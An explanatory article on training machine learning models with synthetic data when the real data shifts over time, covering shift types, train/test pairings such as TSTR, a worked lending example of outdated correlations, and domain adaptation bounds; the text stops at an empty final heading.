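# Models trained on synthetic data under distribution shift, and how drift is detected and corrected

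## Synthetic training data and distribution shift

Synthetic data is data generated by a computer program rather than collected from the world. It may consist of rows in a table, images, sound or text, and machine learning engineers often use it to train models, for example to predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. *Synthetic Data* (Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022), an explainer commissioned by the Royal Society, traces the idea back to the Monte Carlo simulations of Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann in the 1940s.

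A program called a generator produces the synthetic data. Most modern generators are themselves models, fitted to real records from a particular place and period, known as the source data. A model trained on the generator's output therefore learns about that place and period indirectly, and is then used somewhere else or at a later time. Any difference between the training data and the data in use is a distribution shift. A shift that arises over time after the model is deployed is usually called drift.

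### Generators and their uses

CTGAN (Conditional Tabular GAN) is a widely used generator for tabular data. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (Challagundla, Dorodchi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two neural networks in competition. The generator turns random noise into rows, and the discriminator takes in real and generated rows and outputs the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer tell its rows from real ones. Each training step also selects a categorical column and a value, such as "self-employed" under employment type, and requires the generator to produce a row with that value, so that it is also trained on uncommon categories.

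Diffusion models are now a standard choice for generating images. Training adds noise to real images in many small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new image. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) uses a diffusion model to make brain MRI scans for a segmentation task, in which a program marks out regions of the scan.

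A language model can generate labelled text because the prompt can specify the label. For example, if the prompt asks for a negative restaurant review, the resulting review is labelled negative. *EPSVec* (2026) uses this kind of synthetic text, modelled on Yelp reviews and biology paper abstracts.

A simulator may have no source data at all, because its builders can write the rules by hand. Engineers increasingly train AI models on the output of digital twins, which are running computer models of a particular machine or network. One task in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training* (2026) is scheduling data packets in a wireless network with a twin's help. Simulators still depend on assumptions, and in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) argue that these matter at least as much as any link to collected data. The rules of a game or the law of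 gravity can yield dependable data from almost no observations. Assumptions about how people shop or drive are less reliable, and they can go out of date just as source data can.

People use synthetic data for several reasons, of which privacy is the oldest. A hospital that may not release its patients' records can release records of invented patients with similar statistics. Jordon and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee privacy, because an ordinary generator can memorise real records and reproduce them. Synthetic data can also help when real data is scarce, as when a small clinical study has too few patients to train a stable model, or a bank wants more examples of fraud than its records contain. It is also cheaper than collecting real data, since a fitted generator can produce another million rows for very little money.

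Some of these purposes require synthetic data that differs from the source. If a bank generates extra fraud cases, fraud will be far more common in the resulting dataset than in its real accounts. Differential privacy is a formal guarantee that no one person's record can much affect the output. It works by random perturbation, which moves the synthetic distribution away from the source by design, as Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026) point out in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*. A mismatch between synthetic and real data can therefore be either a defect or a consequence of something the user wanted.

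### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write x for the inputs to a model (a patient's age and symptoms, the pixels of an image) and y for the label it has to predict. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it into factors:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

The joint distribution of inputs and labels can be factored into the distribution of inputs and the distribution of labels given an input, or into the distribution of labels and the distribution of inputs given a label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) define shift by letting one factor in a pair change while the other stays fixed.

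Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a clinic that used to treat mostly students starts to treat pensioners. The risk of high blood pressure at seventy is unchanged, but many more of the patients are seventy. A model that estimated the risk correctly at every age would still be correct. But a model trained on few seventy-year-olds probably estimates their risk poorly, and those errors now affect more patients.

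Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, flu is more common in winter than in summer, but people with flu have similar symptoms in both seasons. A change in P(y) normally changes P(y | x) too, so the correct prediction from the same symptoms changes. Suppose that in both seasons, 80% of patients with flu have a fever and 10% of other patients do. If 5% of patients have flu in summer, the chance that a feverish patient has it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. If 30% have flu in winter, the chance rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%.

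A model's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of flu turn out to have it. A model with the summer figures loses its calibration in winter even though it still ranks feverish patients above the rest, so good ranking is not evidence of good calibration.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) that is not due solely to a change in how common the classes are. Suppose y is whether a house sells for more than £300,000, and a railway station opens nearby. The houses on the market have the same number of rooms and the same gardens as before, but a three-bedroom house that used to sell for less than the threshold now sells for more. Both papers define the pure case as one in which P(x) does not change at all, so a drift detector that compares only inputs would find nothing. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls concept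 shift perhaps the hardest of the three kinds of shift to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what a supervised model estimates.

Real changes usually combine more than one type of shift. The station will probably also bring new flats onto the market, which changes P(x). The categories are still useful because the remedies differ. Under covariate shift or label shift, part of the old relation still holds, and reweighting the old examples may be enough. Under concept shift, the old examples have the wrong labels for the new conditions, and reweighting by the inputs alone will not correct them.

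### The source, the generator and the data in use

With ordinary training data, there are two distributions to compare, that of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. Synthetic training data adds a third. Here P is the distribution of the source data, Q is that of the generator's output, and U is that of the data the model is used on. Abdel-Azim and colleagues draw the same distinction in slightly different notation. To illustrate a difference between P and U, they give the example of a model that is trained on one hospital's records and then used at another hospital with different patients, measuring practices and disease prevalence.

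The terms for distribution shift describe the change from P to Q as well as the change from P to U. The bank's extra fraud cases are a deliberate label shift, because Q(y) differs from P(y) while the generator is meant to preserve the features of fraudulent transactions. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users* (2026) applies the same terms to language models that stand in for survey respondents. The simulated panel may contain the wrong mix of people, which is covariate shift. It may also give answers that real people with those profiles would not give, which is concept shift, and correcting the mix does not fix those answers.

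### Four ways to train and test

Since a developer can train on synthetic or real data, and test on either, there are four pairings.

| | Test on synthetic | Test on real |
|---|---|---|
| **Train on synthetic** | TSTS | TSTR |
| **Train on real** | TRTS | TRTR |

TSTS (train on synthetic, test on synthetic) is the only pairing available to a researcher who has only the synthetic data. Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar (2018), in *Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions*, consider a data holder who wants outsiders to find the best algorithm without seeing the real records. The scores don't have to be accurate for this, as long as the algorithms rank in the same order on the synthetic data as they would on the real data. TSTS is much weaker as an estimate of real performance. It tends to run high because, as *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) explains, the training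 and test halves share the generator's mistakes.

*Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* (Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch, 2017) introduced the name TSTR ("train on synthetic, test on real") and described the procedure. The developer splits the real data in two, fits the generator to one part, trains a classifier on the generator's output, and scores that classifier on the other part. If the generator were also fitted to the test records, the score would mean much less, because the generator might have memorised them.

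TRTS does the reverse of TSTR, training the model on real data and testing it on synthetic examples to check whether those examples fit their labels. Hyland and colleagues prefer TSTR because a generator that keeps producing the same few convincing examples can still score well on TRTS. A very high TRTS score may even be a bad sign. Real restaurant reviews are often mixed, and *EPSVec* cautions that generated ones may be easy to classify because they are too obviously positive or negative.

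TRTR (train on real, test on real) is the ordinary procedure and serves as the benchmark. *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* describes comparing it with TSTR (train on synthetic, test on real) as the most common test of usefulness. If the scores are close, the synthetic data is a good proxy for the original. *Synthetic Data* (2020), a different work from the Royal Society explainer of the same title, notes that the result depends on the kind of model. A logistic regression may do equally well on both datasets while a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) does much worse on the synthetic one. *A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients* adds that TSTR assumes the synthetic data is meant to reproduce an existing population. If it was meant to create kinds of patients missing from the source, the source has no such patients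 to test on.

### The generator gap and the time gap

None of the four abbreviations includes a date, and a TSTR score can come from real data of any period. Usually the test records are a random portion of the source data, so they are exactly as old as the records to which the developer fitted the generator. Current records may give a different score. Keeping the two apart yields an identity that holds for any model and any measure of performance:

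TSTS score − score in use = (TSTS score − TSTR score on source-period data) + (TSTR score on source-period data − TSTR score on current data)

The drop from a model's score on synthetic test data to its train-on-synthetic, test-on-real (TSTR) score on current data is the sum of two gaps. The generator gap is the drop from synthetic to real examples of the same period, and the time gap is the drop from old real examples to new ones. The TSTR score for the source period is subtracted in the first gap and added in the second, so it cancels. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender's model correctly classifies 92% of synthetic test cases, 88% of real cases from the source year and 79% of this year's real cases. The total drop of 13 percentage points consists of a generator gap of 4 points and a time gap of 9.

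The generator gap, like the other gap in the identity, compares one model's results on two test sets. It is therefore not the same as the difference between TRTR and TSTR, which compares two models on one test set.

Either gap can be negative, and then the two may offset each other. For example, if a bank fills its synthetic data with difficult fraud cases, its model may do better on real source-period accounts than on synthetic ones. If performance has since fallen by the same amount, the TSTS score will coincidentally match the score in use.

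Jordon and colleagues, in the Royal Society explainer, advise that any tool meant for the real world should have its final evaluation on real data. This is sound advice, but it doesn't specify how recent the real data must be. A test on held-out source records can show the full difference between the synthetic data and its source, but not any change in real-world data since those records were collected.

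A perfect generator would close the generator gap but not the time gap. If Q and P were the same distribution, every model would have the same expected score on synthetic test cases as on real source-period test cases, so the generator gap would be zero apart from sampling noise. The time gap compares a model's score under P with its score under U, and making Q equal to P does not bring P closer to U. The developer would have a model as good as one trained on a source dataset of the same size, and it would lose accuracy over time in the same way.

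A better generator can even widen the time gap. If a crude generator fails to reproduce some relation in the source data, the model never learns to rely on it, so its score doesn't drop when the relation breaks down. A perfect generator reproduces the relation fully, so the model scores higher on source-period data but can lose more when the relation breaks down.

Recurring variation is a partial exception. Challagundla and colleagues write that a generator fitted to a static snapshot "represents only that period", but they allow that a generator can reproduce recurring patterns if its data include time explicitly and cover the cycle. A generator fitted to several years of dated clinic records could produce realistic records for January, but not the effects of a new vaccine. For non-recurring changes, they conclude, the developer needs either observations from the target period or explicit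 assumptions about it.

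## How outdated correlations inflate test scores

A correlation between a feature and the label is outdated if it held in the source data but has since weakened, vanished or reversed. A model trained on synthetic data can learn an outdated correlation and still score well on synthetic test data, because the test rows contain the same correlation.

1. A developer collects source data.
2. The developer fits a generator to those records.
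3. The generator produces synthetic rows.
4. The developer splits the synthetic rows at random into a training set and a test set.
5. The developer trains a model on the training set and scores it on the test set.

The source data begins to age as soon as the developer has collected it, and the generator may get some of its relations wrong. Both problems arise before the split in step 4, which assigns rows to the two sets at random. The test set therefore contains the same generator errors as the training set and is just as old. Both sets are samples from Q, the distribution of the generator's output, so the TSTS (train on synthetic, test on synthetic) score of a model f is an estimate of

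accuracy under Q = the sum of Q(x, y) over all pairs (x, y) with f(x) = y

This formula contains neither P, the distribution of the source data, nor U, the distribution of the data in use, so changes in U since the developer collected the source data do not affect the TSTS score. Generating more test rows gives a more precise estimate of accuracy under Q, but accuracy under Q may be far from accuracy under U.

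A random split of real records hides their age too. With synthetic records, the split also hides the generator's errors.

### An example with two features

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and half of the applicants do. The model uses two yes-or-no features. S is whether the applicant repaid an earlier loan, and A is whether the applicant works in an industry that was growing when the lender collected the source data. A feature matches the label if it is "yes" for someone who repays or "no" for someone who does not.

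S matches the label 80% of the time in every period. A matched it 90% of the time in the source data, but the fortunes of those industries have changed, and A now matches only 60% of the time. The generator slightly exaggerates the old relation, so A matches 95% of the time in the synthetic data. These rates are the same for people who repay and people who don't. A and S are independent given the label, so among people with the same label, knowing A does not help predict S.

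These invented figures determine how many of every 1,000 rows fall into each group. For example, both features match in 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of synthetic rows.

| Per 1,000 rows | Synthetic data | Source data | Current data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and S both match | 760 | 720 | 480 |
| Only A matches | 190 | 180 | 120 |
| Only S matches | 40 | 80 | 320 |
| Neither matches | 10 | 20 | 80 |

When A and S agree, the best prediction is the answer they share. They disagree in 230 of the 1,000 synthetic rows, and A is right in 190 of those, so the best classifier on synthetic data always follows A. It scores 95% on synthetic test data, 90% on real data from the source period and 60% on current data, so the generator gap is 5 percentage points and the time gap is 30. A classifier that followed S would score 80% on all three.

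Comparing this model with one trained on the real source data would not reveal the problem. Feature A gives the correct label in 180 of the 260 source rows where the features disagree, so the best classifier on real source data also follows A. Both models score 90% on source-period test records, so the synthetic data appears to be a perfect substitute for the real data on this common test.

Of the 30 points in the time gap, 10 are unavoidable, because A now carries less information about repayment and the best possible score with these two features has fallen from 90% to 80%. The model loses the other 20 by relying on A when S has become the better predictor.

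The model's probabilities are also wrong. When the features disagree, a model that has learned the synthetic data perfectly gives A's answer a probability of 190/230, or about 83%. In current data, A's answer is right in only 120 of 440 such cases, or about 27%. The features also disagree more often, for 44% of applicants now compared with 26% in the source data.

This is a concept shift, because the same pair of inputs now implies a different chance of repayment. The distribution of inputs has changed too, but only in how often the features agree. Each feature is still "yes" for half of all applicants, so a lender who monitored the features one at a time would not detect either change.

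### Copying an old correlation

A perfect generator would have reproduced A's 90% match rate. The best classifier would still have followed A, scoring 90% on synthetic data, 90% on source-period data and 60% now. The lender would have had a more accurate TSTS score for the source period but the same model. No one could have predicted the drop from the source data, because A was the better predictor at the time.

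### Strengthening a correlation

In the lender's case, raising A's match rate from 90% to 95% inflates the TSTS score without changing any yes-or-no prediction. Strengthening a correlation does more harm when two features are about equally predictive. Suppose A had matched only 78% of the time in the source data. A model trained on a faithful copy would follow S and score 80% in every period. If the generator raised A's match rate to 83%, the model would follow A instead and score 83% on synthetic data, 78% on source-period data and 60% on current data. Compared with following S, the generator's error would lower the score by only 2 points on source-period data, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise, but by 20 points on current data.

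According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), generative models over-represent the majority patterns in their training data, and a model trained on their output can exaggerate their social biases. Repeated rounds of such training can compound the effect.

In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models to generate images from collections with strong misleading correlations. In one collection, Waterbirds, the background (land or water) goes with the bird's species 95% of the time. They argue that when a correlation is this strong, a model mostly learns what typical members of a class look like, including their background. They generated 1,000 images per class. Two annotators checked each image for the expected bias, and a captioning program counted how often words such as "land" and "water" appeared in its descriptions.

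One likely contributor is guidance, a common setting that makes generated images fit their label more closely. The network predicts the noise in an image twice, once with the class label and once without. If e(y) is the prediction with label y and e is the prediction without it, the sampler uses

(1 + w) e(y) − w e

where w is the guidance strength. At w = 0 the sampler simply uses the prediction with the label. Larger values push the image further towards whatever distinguishes the class, and reduce variety. If water distinguishes one class of birds in the training images, guidance can push towards water as well as towards the bird.

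Ciranni and colleagues used this tendency to sort real training images by whether they fit the correlation. They trained a classifier on the generated images alone and ran it on the real ones. The images it misclassified tended to be those that broke the pattern, such as a waterbird on land. Sorting images this way was 89% accurate on Waterbirds and 96% on a set of faces in which age and gender were correlated. This is good evidence that the generated images carried the correlation strongly enough for a classifier to rely on it. It provides little evidence about tables in which a correlation holds 80% or 90% of the time, since the argument depends on exceptions being rare.

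Generators can also weaken relations, which can be as harmful as exaggerating them. If A matched 78% of the time in both the source and the synthetic data, but the generator weakened S from 80% to 70%, the model would again rely on A and score 60% on current data. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) tests whether generators preserve signals such as the speed of successive transactions and links between accounts, which the original publications on these generators had not checked.

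### Pooling several periods

A developer may also combine records from several years into one table and leave out the dates. Suppose the lender's table has equal numbers of rows from four years, and A matched 90% of the time in the first three but only 60% in the last. Across the whole table, A matches 82.5% of the time, still more often than S. A model trained on a perfect synthetic copy would follow A and score 82.5% on synthetic test data, but 60% on data like the last year's.

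Here the source data did contain evidence of the shift, but pooling removed the information needed to tell the years apart. With the year included as a feature, a model could have learned to follow A in the first three years and S in the last, and would have scored 80% on current data. The mix of years also matters. If half the rows had come from the last year, A would have matched 75% of the time overall and the model would have followed S.

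Many standard checks on synthetic tables also pool records across periods, so they can miss errors that affect particular periods. *Seq2Synth* (Kwon, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared eight generators on dated records such as shop sales, bank transactions and mortgages. On one set of bank records, a generator called ClavaDDPM scored 0.948 out of 1 for similarity to the real data with all periods pooled, but 0.691 with records compared within each time interval. The two scores combine somewhat different measures, so the gap is not purely due to pooling. On one set of mortgage records, the same generator scored higher by interval (0.965) than on the pooled data (0.900).

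Including dates does not help much if the generator gets them wrong. In the shop sales data, every shop has one row per day, so the real records score 1 for unique dates. ClavaDDPM scored 0.629 because it often gave a shop several rows with the same date. Kwon and colleagues recommend that generators treat dates as an ordered sequence rather than as just another number.

Some generators reproduce change over time. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses a generator called CaDrift to imitate ELEC2, a stream of electricity market data. It finds that the distance between real and generated data at the same positions in the stream stays fairly stable, although the seasonal patterns don't match perfectly. A synthetic stream like this preserves the changes in its source data, but not any that happened later.

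### How large the inflation can be

Boris van Breugel, Zhaozhi Qian and Mihaela van der Schaar measured the generator gap in *Synthetic data, real errors*. In one experiment they fitted CTGAN generators with different numbers of hidden layers to SEER, a dataset of prostate cancer patients. They split each synthetic dataset at random, trained a random forest on one part, and tested it both on the other part and on real patients whose records the generator had not seen. Over ten runs, accuracy on real patients was about the same whatever the generator's depth, but accuracy on synthetic patients was much higher for the deeper generators. A developer who saw only the synthetic scores would have concluded that the deeper generators produced more useful data.

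The cause of the inflated scores has been called a synthetic version of data leakage. In ordinary leakage, information from the test set gets into training. In the synthetic version, a generator that overfits its source data produces accidental patterns, and a model scores higher for learning them even though they do not exist among real patients.

In a second experiment, the researchers fitted 20 CTGAN generators to each of five datasets, trained a small neural network on each generator's output, and scored each network in several ways. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect. Moons and Circles are artificial datasets with two features each, Adult Income is census data, and the Covid-19 records come from Mexico.

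| Dataset | Real test data | Test data from the same generator | Test data from other generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.775 | 0.892 | 0.753 |
| Circles | 0.508 | 0.819 | 0.506 |
| Adult Income | 0.785 | 0.784 | 0.775 |
| SEER | 0.711 | 0.877 | 0.769 |
| Covid-19 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.815 |
| Mean | 0.738 | 0.841 | 0.724 |

Testing on data from the same generator overstated performance by about 0.10 on average, or about 0.05 without the Circles dataset. It did not overstate performance on Adult Income, and it understated performance on the Covid-19 data. The generator gap can be large, as it was for the cancer patients, but its size and direction vary by dataset.

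The inflation also affected which model looked best. Seven types of classifier were trained on synthetic SEER data. Logistic regression did best on real patients, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, came fourth. On test data from the same generator, the two swapped places. A flexible model can learn more of the generator's mistakes and so score higher on a test that contains them. Increasing the synthetic dataset from 500 to 20,000 rows made the problem worse, because the flexible models had more data to learn those mistakes from. A data holder who wants outsiders to compare algorithms on synthetic data therefore risks getting a misleading ranking.

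### Testing on other generators' data

To avoid inflated test scores, *Synthetic data, real errors* proposes fitting several generators of the same kind, each from a different random starting point, and keeping their outputs separate. The developer trains a model on one generator's data and tests it on data from the others. Accidental patterns that appear in only one generator's output then no longer raise the model's score.

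The last column of the table shows this method's results. The average absolute difference from the real score falls from 0.135 to 0.038. The method still overstates performance on SEER by 0.058, and it does slightly worse than the simpler test on the Covid-19 data. It tends to give scores that are slightly too low, because disagreements between generators make the labels harder to predict. On SEER, it ranked all seven classifiers in the same order as the real test data did.

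An ensemble of generators can also improve the model itself. The developer trains one classifier on each generator's synthetic dataset and averages the classifiers' predictions. Across six datasets, van Breugel and his co-authors measured a mean AUC of 0.889 on real data for a classifier trained on a single synthetic dataset. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) With 20 generators the mean was 0.929, about the same as the 0.927 for a classifier trained on the real data.

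This method addresses the generator gap only to the extent that the generators make different mistakes. Suppose the lender fits five generators, and A matches the label 95%, 87%, 92%, 88% and 93% of the time in their respective outputs. A model trained on the first generator's output follows A and averages 90% on the other four, the same as its score on real source-period data. But if all five generators exaggerated the correlation to 95%, the lender would still see a score of 95%. The paper acknowledges that errors common to all the generators need further research.

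Using several generators doesn't close the time gap, because they all learn from the same source data and reproduce A's old relation to repayment. The model's accuracy on current applicants is still 60%. The paper discusses the option of fitting each generator to a separate part of the source data, which would make their errors more independent, but parts chosen at random would be as outdated as the full dataset. The lender could instead fit one generator to each year of data. Differences between the generators might then reveal a change within those years, but not one that happened later.

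### Assumptions that nobody updates

The assumptions built into a generator may be out of date even when its source data is recent. Cofone and colleagues warn that a developer may overlook the need to revise these assumptions, especially once they are part of a routine for adding synthetic rows to a dataset. Their argument is legal and conceptual, and they do not measure how often this happens.

Amazon's attempt to build an algorithm for ranking job applicants illustrates the difficulty. The company trained it on past résumés, most of them from men, and it learned to penalise signs that an applicant was a woman. Adding synthetic résumés from successful women might not solve the problem, because someone would have to decide what those résumés should look like, and the women Amazon had hired in the past might not be typical of those who would succeed now. The qualities that make an employee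 successful might also change in a more balanced workforce. A generator that copied the old link between résumés and success would produce data that assumed the link still held.

Cofone and colleagues also point out that filling gaps with synthetic rows can make a dataset look more complete than it is. Noisy or missing data gives users a reason to doubt the results, and a large, tidy synthetic dataset removes that warning even if its assumptions are years old. They recommend that developers who disclose how they made a synthetic dataset also disclose the assumptions behind it. The lender would disclose the source year and the assumption that A still predicts repayment, and someone could check that assumption against recent loans.

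### Measuring the time gap

To measure the time gap directly, a researcher needs real test records from both the source period and a later one, and the later records must not have been used to build the generator. Published measurements of this kind are hard to find, although several studies include parts of this design.

In one test, Kwon and colleagues trained a model on synthetic data and scored it on real records from later dates. They checked which measures of generator quality went with better scores on four datasets of shop sales and mortgages. Similarity to the real data over time had an average rank correlation of 0.68 with the scores, compared with 0.40 for similarity in the pooled data. This supports checking dated records separately, though the averages are rough because they come from only four datasets and at most eight generators. The test doesn't include a matching score on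 source-period data, so a low score could come from the generator, from changes in the world, or from both.

*Drift Happens* (2026) divides data into time slices, holds back 30% of each slice for testing, and measures how much worse a model performs on later slices than on held-back records from the periods it was trained on. The same design would measure this drop for a model trained on synthetic data if the researcher fitted the generator only to the earlier training records.

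According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), a generative adversarial network produced the Bank Account Fraud dataset from anonymised bank records, and the dataset includes changes over time. Its later test records are also synthetic, so a fall in a model's score could reflect a real change in fraud or a mistake in how the generator reproduced it.

The time gap probably matters. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) attributes models' failure on later tabular data to the assumption in training that old and new records come from the same distribution. Training on a faithful synthetic copy of the old records relies on the same assumption. It is still unclear how many points models typically lose this way, and whether generators' errors make the loss larger or smaller.

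## When learning from synthetic data carries over to real data

Domain adaptation is the branch of learning theory about models trained on one distribution and used on another. Its theorems give conditions under which low error on synthetic data guarantees low error on real data. The lender's model, which was 95% accurate on synthetic data and 60% accurate on current applicants, meets only some of these conditions.

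### A bound on the error in use

In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved the standard bound. It covers any classifier h from a class H, the set of all classifiers that a training method could produce. If Q is the training distribution and U is the distribution in use, then

error of h under U ≤ error of h under Q + ½d + λ

The divergence d depends only on the inputs. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the inputs from Q and some share of the inputs from U, and d is twice the largest gap between those shares across all pairs of classifiers in H. The term λ is the lowest sum of error under Q and error under U that any single classifier in H achieves.

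The lender's figures illustrate the proof. The model relies on feature A (work in a growing industry) and misclassifies 5% of synthetic applicants. The best single classifier for both datasets relies on feature S (repayment of an earlier loan) and misclassifies 20% of applicants in each, so λ, the sum of its two error rates, is 40 percentage points.

1. The model can be wrong about a current applicant only if the S classifier is wrong too or the two disagree. Its error under U is therefore at most 20% plus their rate of disagreement on current data.
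2. They disagree on 44% of current applicants and 23% of synthetic ones. No other pair of classifiers has a larger gap, so ½d is 21 points.
3. Whenever they disagree about a synthetic applicant, one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement on synthetic data is therefore at most 5% + 20%.

These steps add up to a bound of 20 + 21 + 5 + 20 = 66%. The model's actual error on current applicants is 40%, so the bound holds but is loose. The same calculation for real data from the source period gives much lower figures.

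| Percentage points | Source-period data | Current data |
|---|---|---|
| Error on synthetic data | 5 | 5 |
| ½d | 3 | 21 |
| λ | 15 | 40 |
| Upper bound | 23 | 66 |
| Actual error | 10 | 40 |

An outdated correlation increases λ, because no single classifier can do well both where the correlation holds and where it no longer does. In this example it also increases d, since A and S now agree less often, but it doesn't always. If the lender used A alone, d would be zero, because half of the applicants in each dataset have a "yes" for A, while λ would be 45 points.

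A developer can estimate d from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell synthetic inputs from current ones. The better the classifier does, the larger d is. Estimating λ requires current labels, which the lender won't have until recent borrowers have repaid or defaulted. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds similar terms throughout this family of bounds and warns that adaptation can fail even when the divergence between the inputs is zero.

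### Inputs that the generator covers

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, study two-class problems where labels depend on inputs in the same way in real and synthetic data, and only the distribution of inputs differs. They prove different results depending on how fully the synthetic inputs cover the real ones.

In the favourable case, the generator can produce every kind of input that occurs in the real data, and the density ratio P(x)/Q(x), which compares how common an input is in real and synthetic data, stays below some limit M. If the generator produces one kind of applicant a tenth as often as it occurs in the real data, the ratio for those applicants is 10. Abdel-Azim and colleagues note that when inputs relate to labels in the same way in both datasets, error on real data is the average error on synthetic data weighted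 by this ratio. A mistake on an input that is too rare in the synthetic data can therefore count at most M times as much in real use.

With probability at least 1 − δ, a model trained on n synthetic examples then satisfies

error under P − lowest possible error under P ≤ C √(ε + r)

r = [J + log(1/γ) (1 + √log(2/δ))] / √n

- ε is the approximation error, the average distance between the true label probabilities and those of the best model in the class. More data does not reduce it.
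- J measures how rich the class of models is. A richer class needs more examples.
- γ is the smallest probability that the model can give to either label, so log(1/γ) is the largest possible loss on one example.
- δ is the chance that the bound fails.
- C is a constant that grows with √M but does not depend on n.

Learning rates carry over in the sense that, apart from the constant, this bound is the same as the one that applies when training and test data come from one distribution. If ε is zero, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many examples.

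A weaker condition allows the ratio to be unbounded, provided the average of its s-th power over synthetic inputs is finite for some s above 1. The square root then becomes the power 1/(2t), where 1/s + 1/t = 1. For s = 2 this is a fourth root, and halving the bound takes 256 times as many examples. A generator that rarely produces some common real inputs may still be usable, but training on its output can take far more examples.

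Odunlami and colleagues tested the favourable case with points in a plane. The real points filled a ring, and the synthetic points filled a disk containing it. They trained small neural networks on each kind of data with 100 random seeds and tested them all on real points. Error fell at a similar rate for both, but with few training examples the synthetic runs varied much more, because few of the synthetic points might happen to land in the ring. They recommend planning for many more synthetic examples than would be needed with real data.

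The coverage condition is hard to verify. Generative adversarial networks turn a short vector of random numbers into an image, so their outputs may occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible images, and real images may lie outside it. It is less clear whether diffusion models fail the condition, because they may give every image some positive probability.

The lender's synthetic data, by contrast, covers the real data well. All four combinations of A and S occur in it, and the largest density ratio is 44/23, or about 1.9. The model still fails because the relation between the inputs and the label has changed.

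### Inputs outside the generator's range

Suppose 10% of real applicants are self-employed, but the generator never produces a self-employed applicant. Two models could give identical answers for everyone else, while one is right about every self-employed applicant and the other is wrong about all of them. Their error rates would be the same on synthetic data, even with an infinite test set, but would differ by 10 percentage points on real data.

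Odunlami and colleagues prove this in general. If the class of models is flexible enough, it contains a classifier with nearly the lowest possible error on the synthetic data and nearly the highest possible error on the uncovered inputs. When none of the real inputs are covered, its error is nearly the highest possible on all the real data. The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists. The classifier a developer gets depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training algorithm.

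A second experiment in the plane began with identical real and synthetic disks and gradually moved the synthetic one away. When it moved across the boundary between the classes, one class disappeared from the training data, and error on real points jumped almost at once to the level of random guessing. At a shift of about 0.225, the best runs still had the lowest possible error, while the worst were no better than chance. When the disk moved along the boundary, both classes stayed in the training data, and the typical run did much better than chance even when the disks did not overlap. A developer with only synthetic data could not tell which case applied.

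### Closeness and smoothness

All of this can still matter when the synthetic inputs are very close to the real ones. A common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. A small distance doesn't guarantee that learning will carry over, because two sets of points can be close together without sharing a single point.

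*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with one-dimensional inputs. The real inputs are 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1, all labelled 1, and the synthetic inputs are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, all labelled 0. No input occurs in both sets, so a single labelling rule fits them all. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of inputs is only 0.01, yet a classifier that always predicts 0 makes no mistakes on the synthetic data and is wrong about every real input.

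The same paper proves that, without labels from the target distribution, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed given only a shared label relation and a small divergence d, or only a shared label relation and a small λ. A small d and a small λ together are enough, as the bound of the same year implies.

The example depends on a label that flips every time the input changes by 0.01. Odunlami and colleagues rule out such cases with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function can change as its input changes. They apply it to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the first label's probability to the second's. The log-odds are positive when the first label is more likely and negative when the second is.

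Take a synthetic input x for which the model chooses the same label as the best possible classifier. Suppose the model's log-odds there are 2 and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. They cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.5, so the model's answer stays the same that far out. If the true log-odds are 1 and have the same limit, the best answer stays the same within 0.25. The model is therefore as good as the best classifier everywhere within 0.25 of x. Drawing a ball of the appropriate radius around every such synthetic input gives the guarantee

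error under P − lowest possible error under P ≤ probability that a real input lies outside all the balls

If the balls contain every real input, the model does as well as possible on real data, even if no real input matches a synthetic one exactly.

A second bound again uses the Wasserstein distance W, adding L × W to the terms under the square root in the bound for covered inputs. L is larger when the model and the true label probabilities can change faster. On the line, the label probability goes from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01, a rate of 100 per unit, so L × W is not small even though W is small.

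Both guarantees are hard to use. Nobody knows how fast the true log-odds change, and forcing the model to be smoother can make it fit worse, which raises ε.

### A test with generated images

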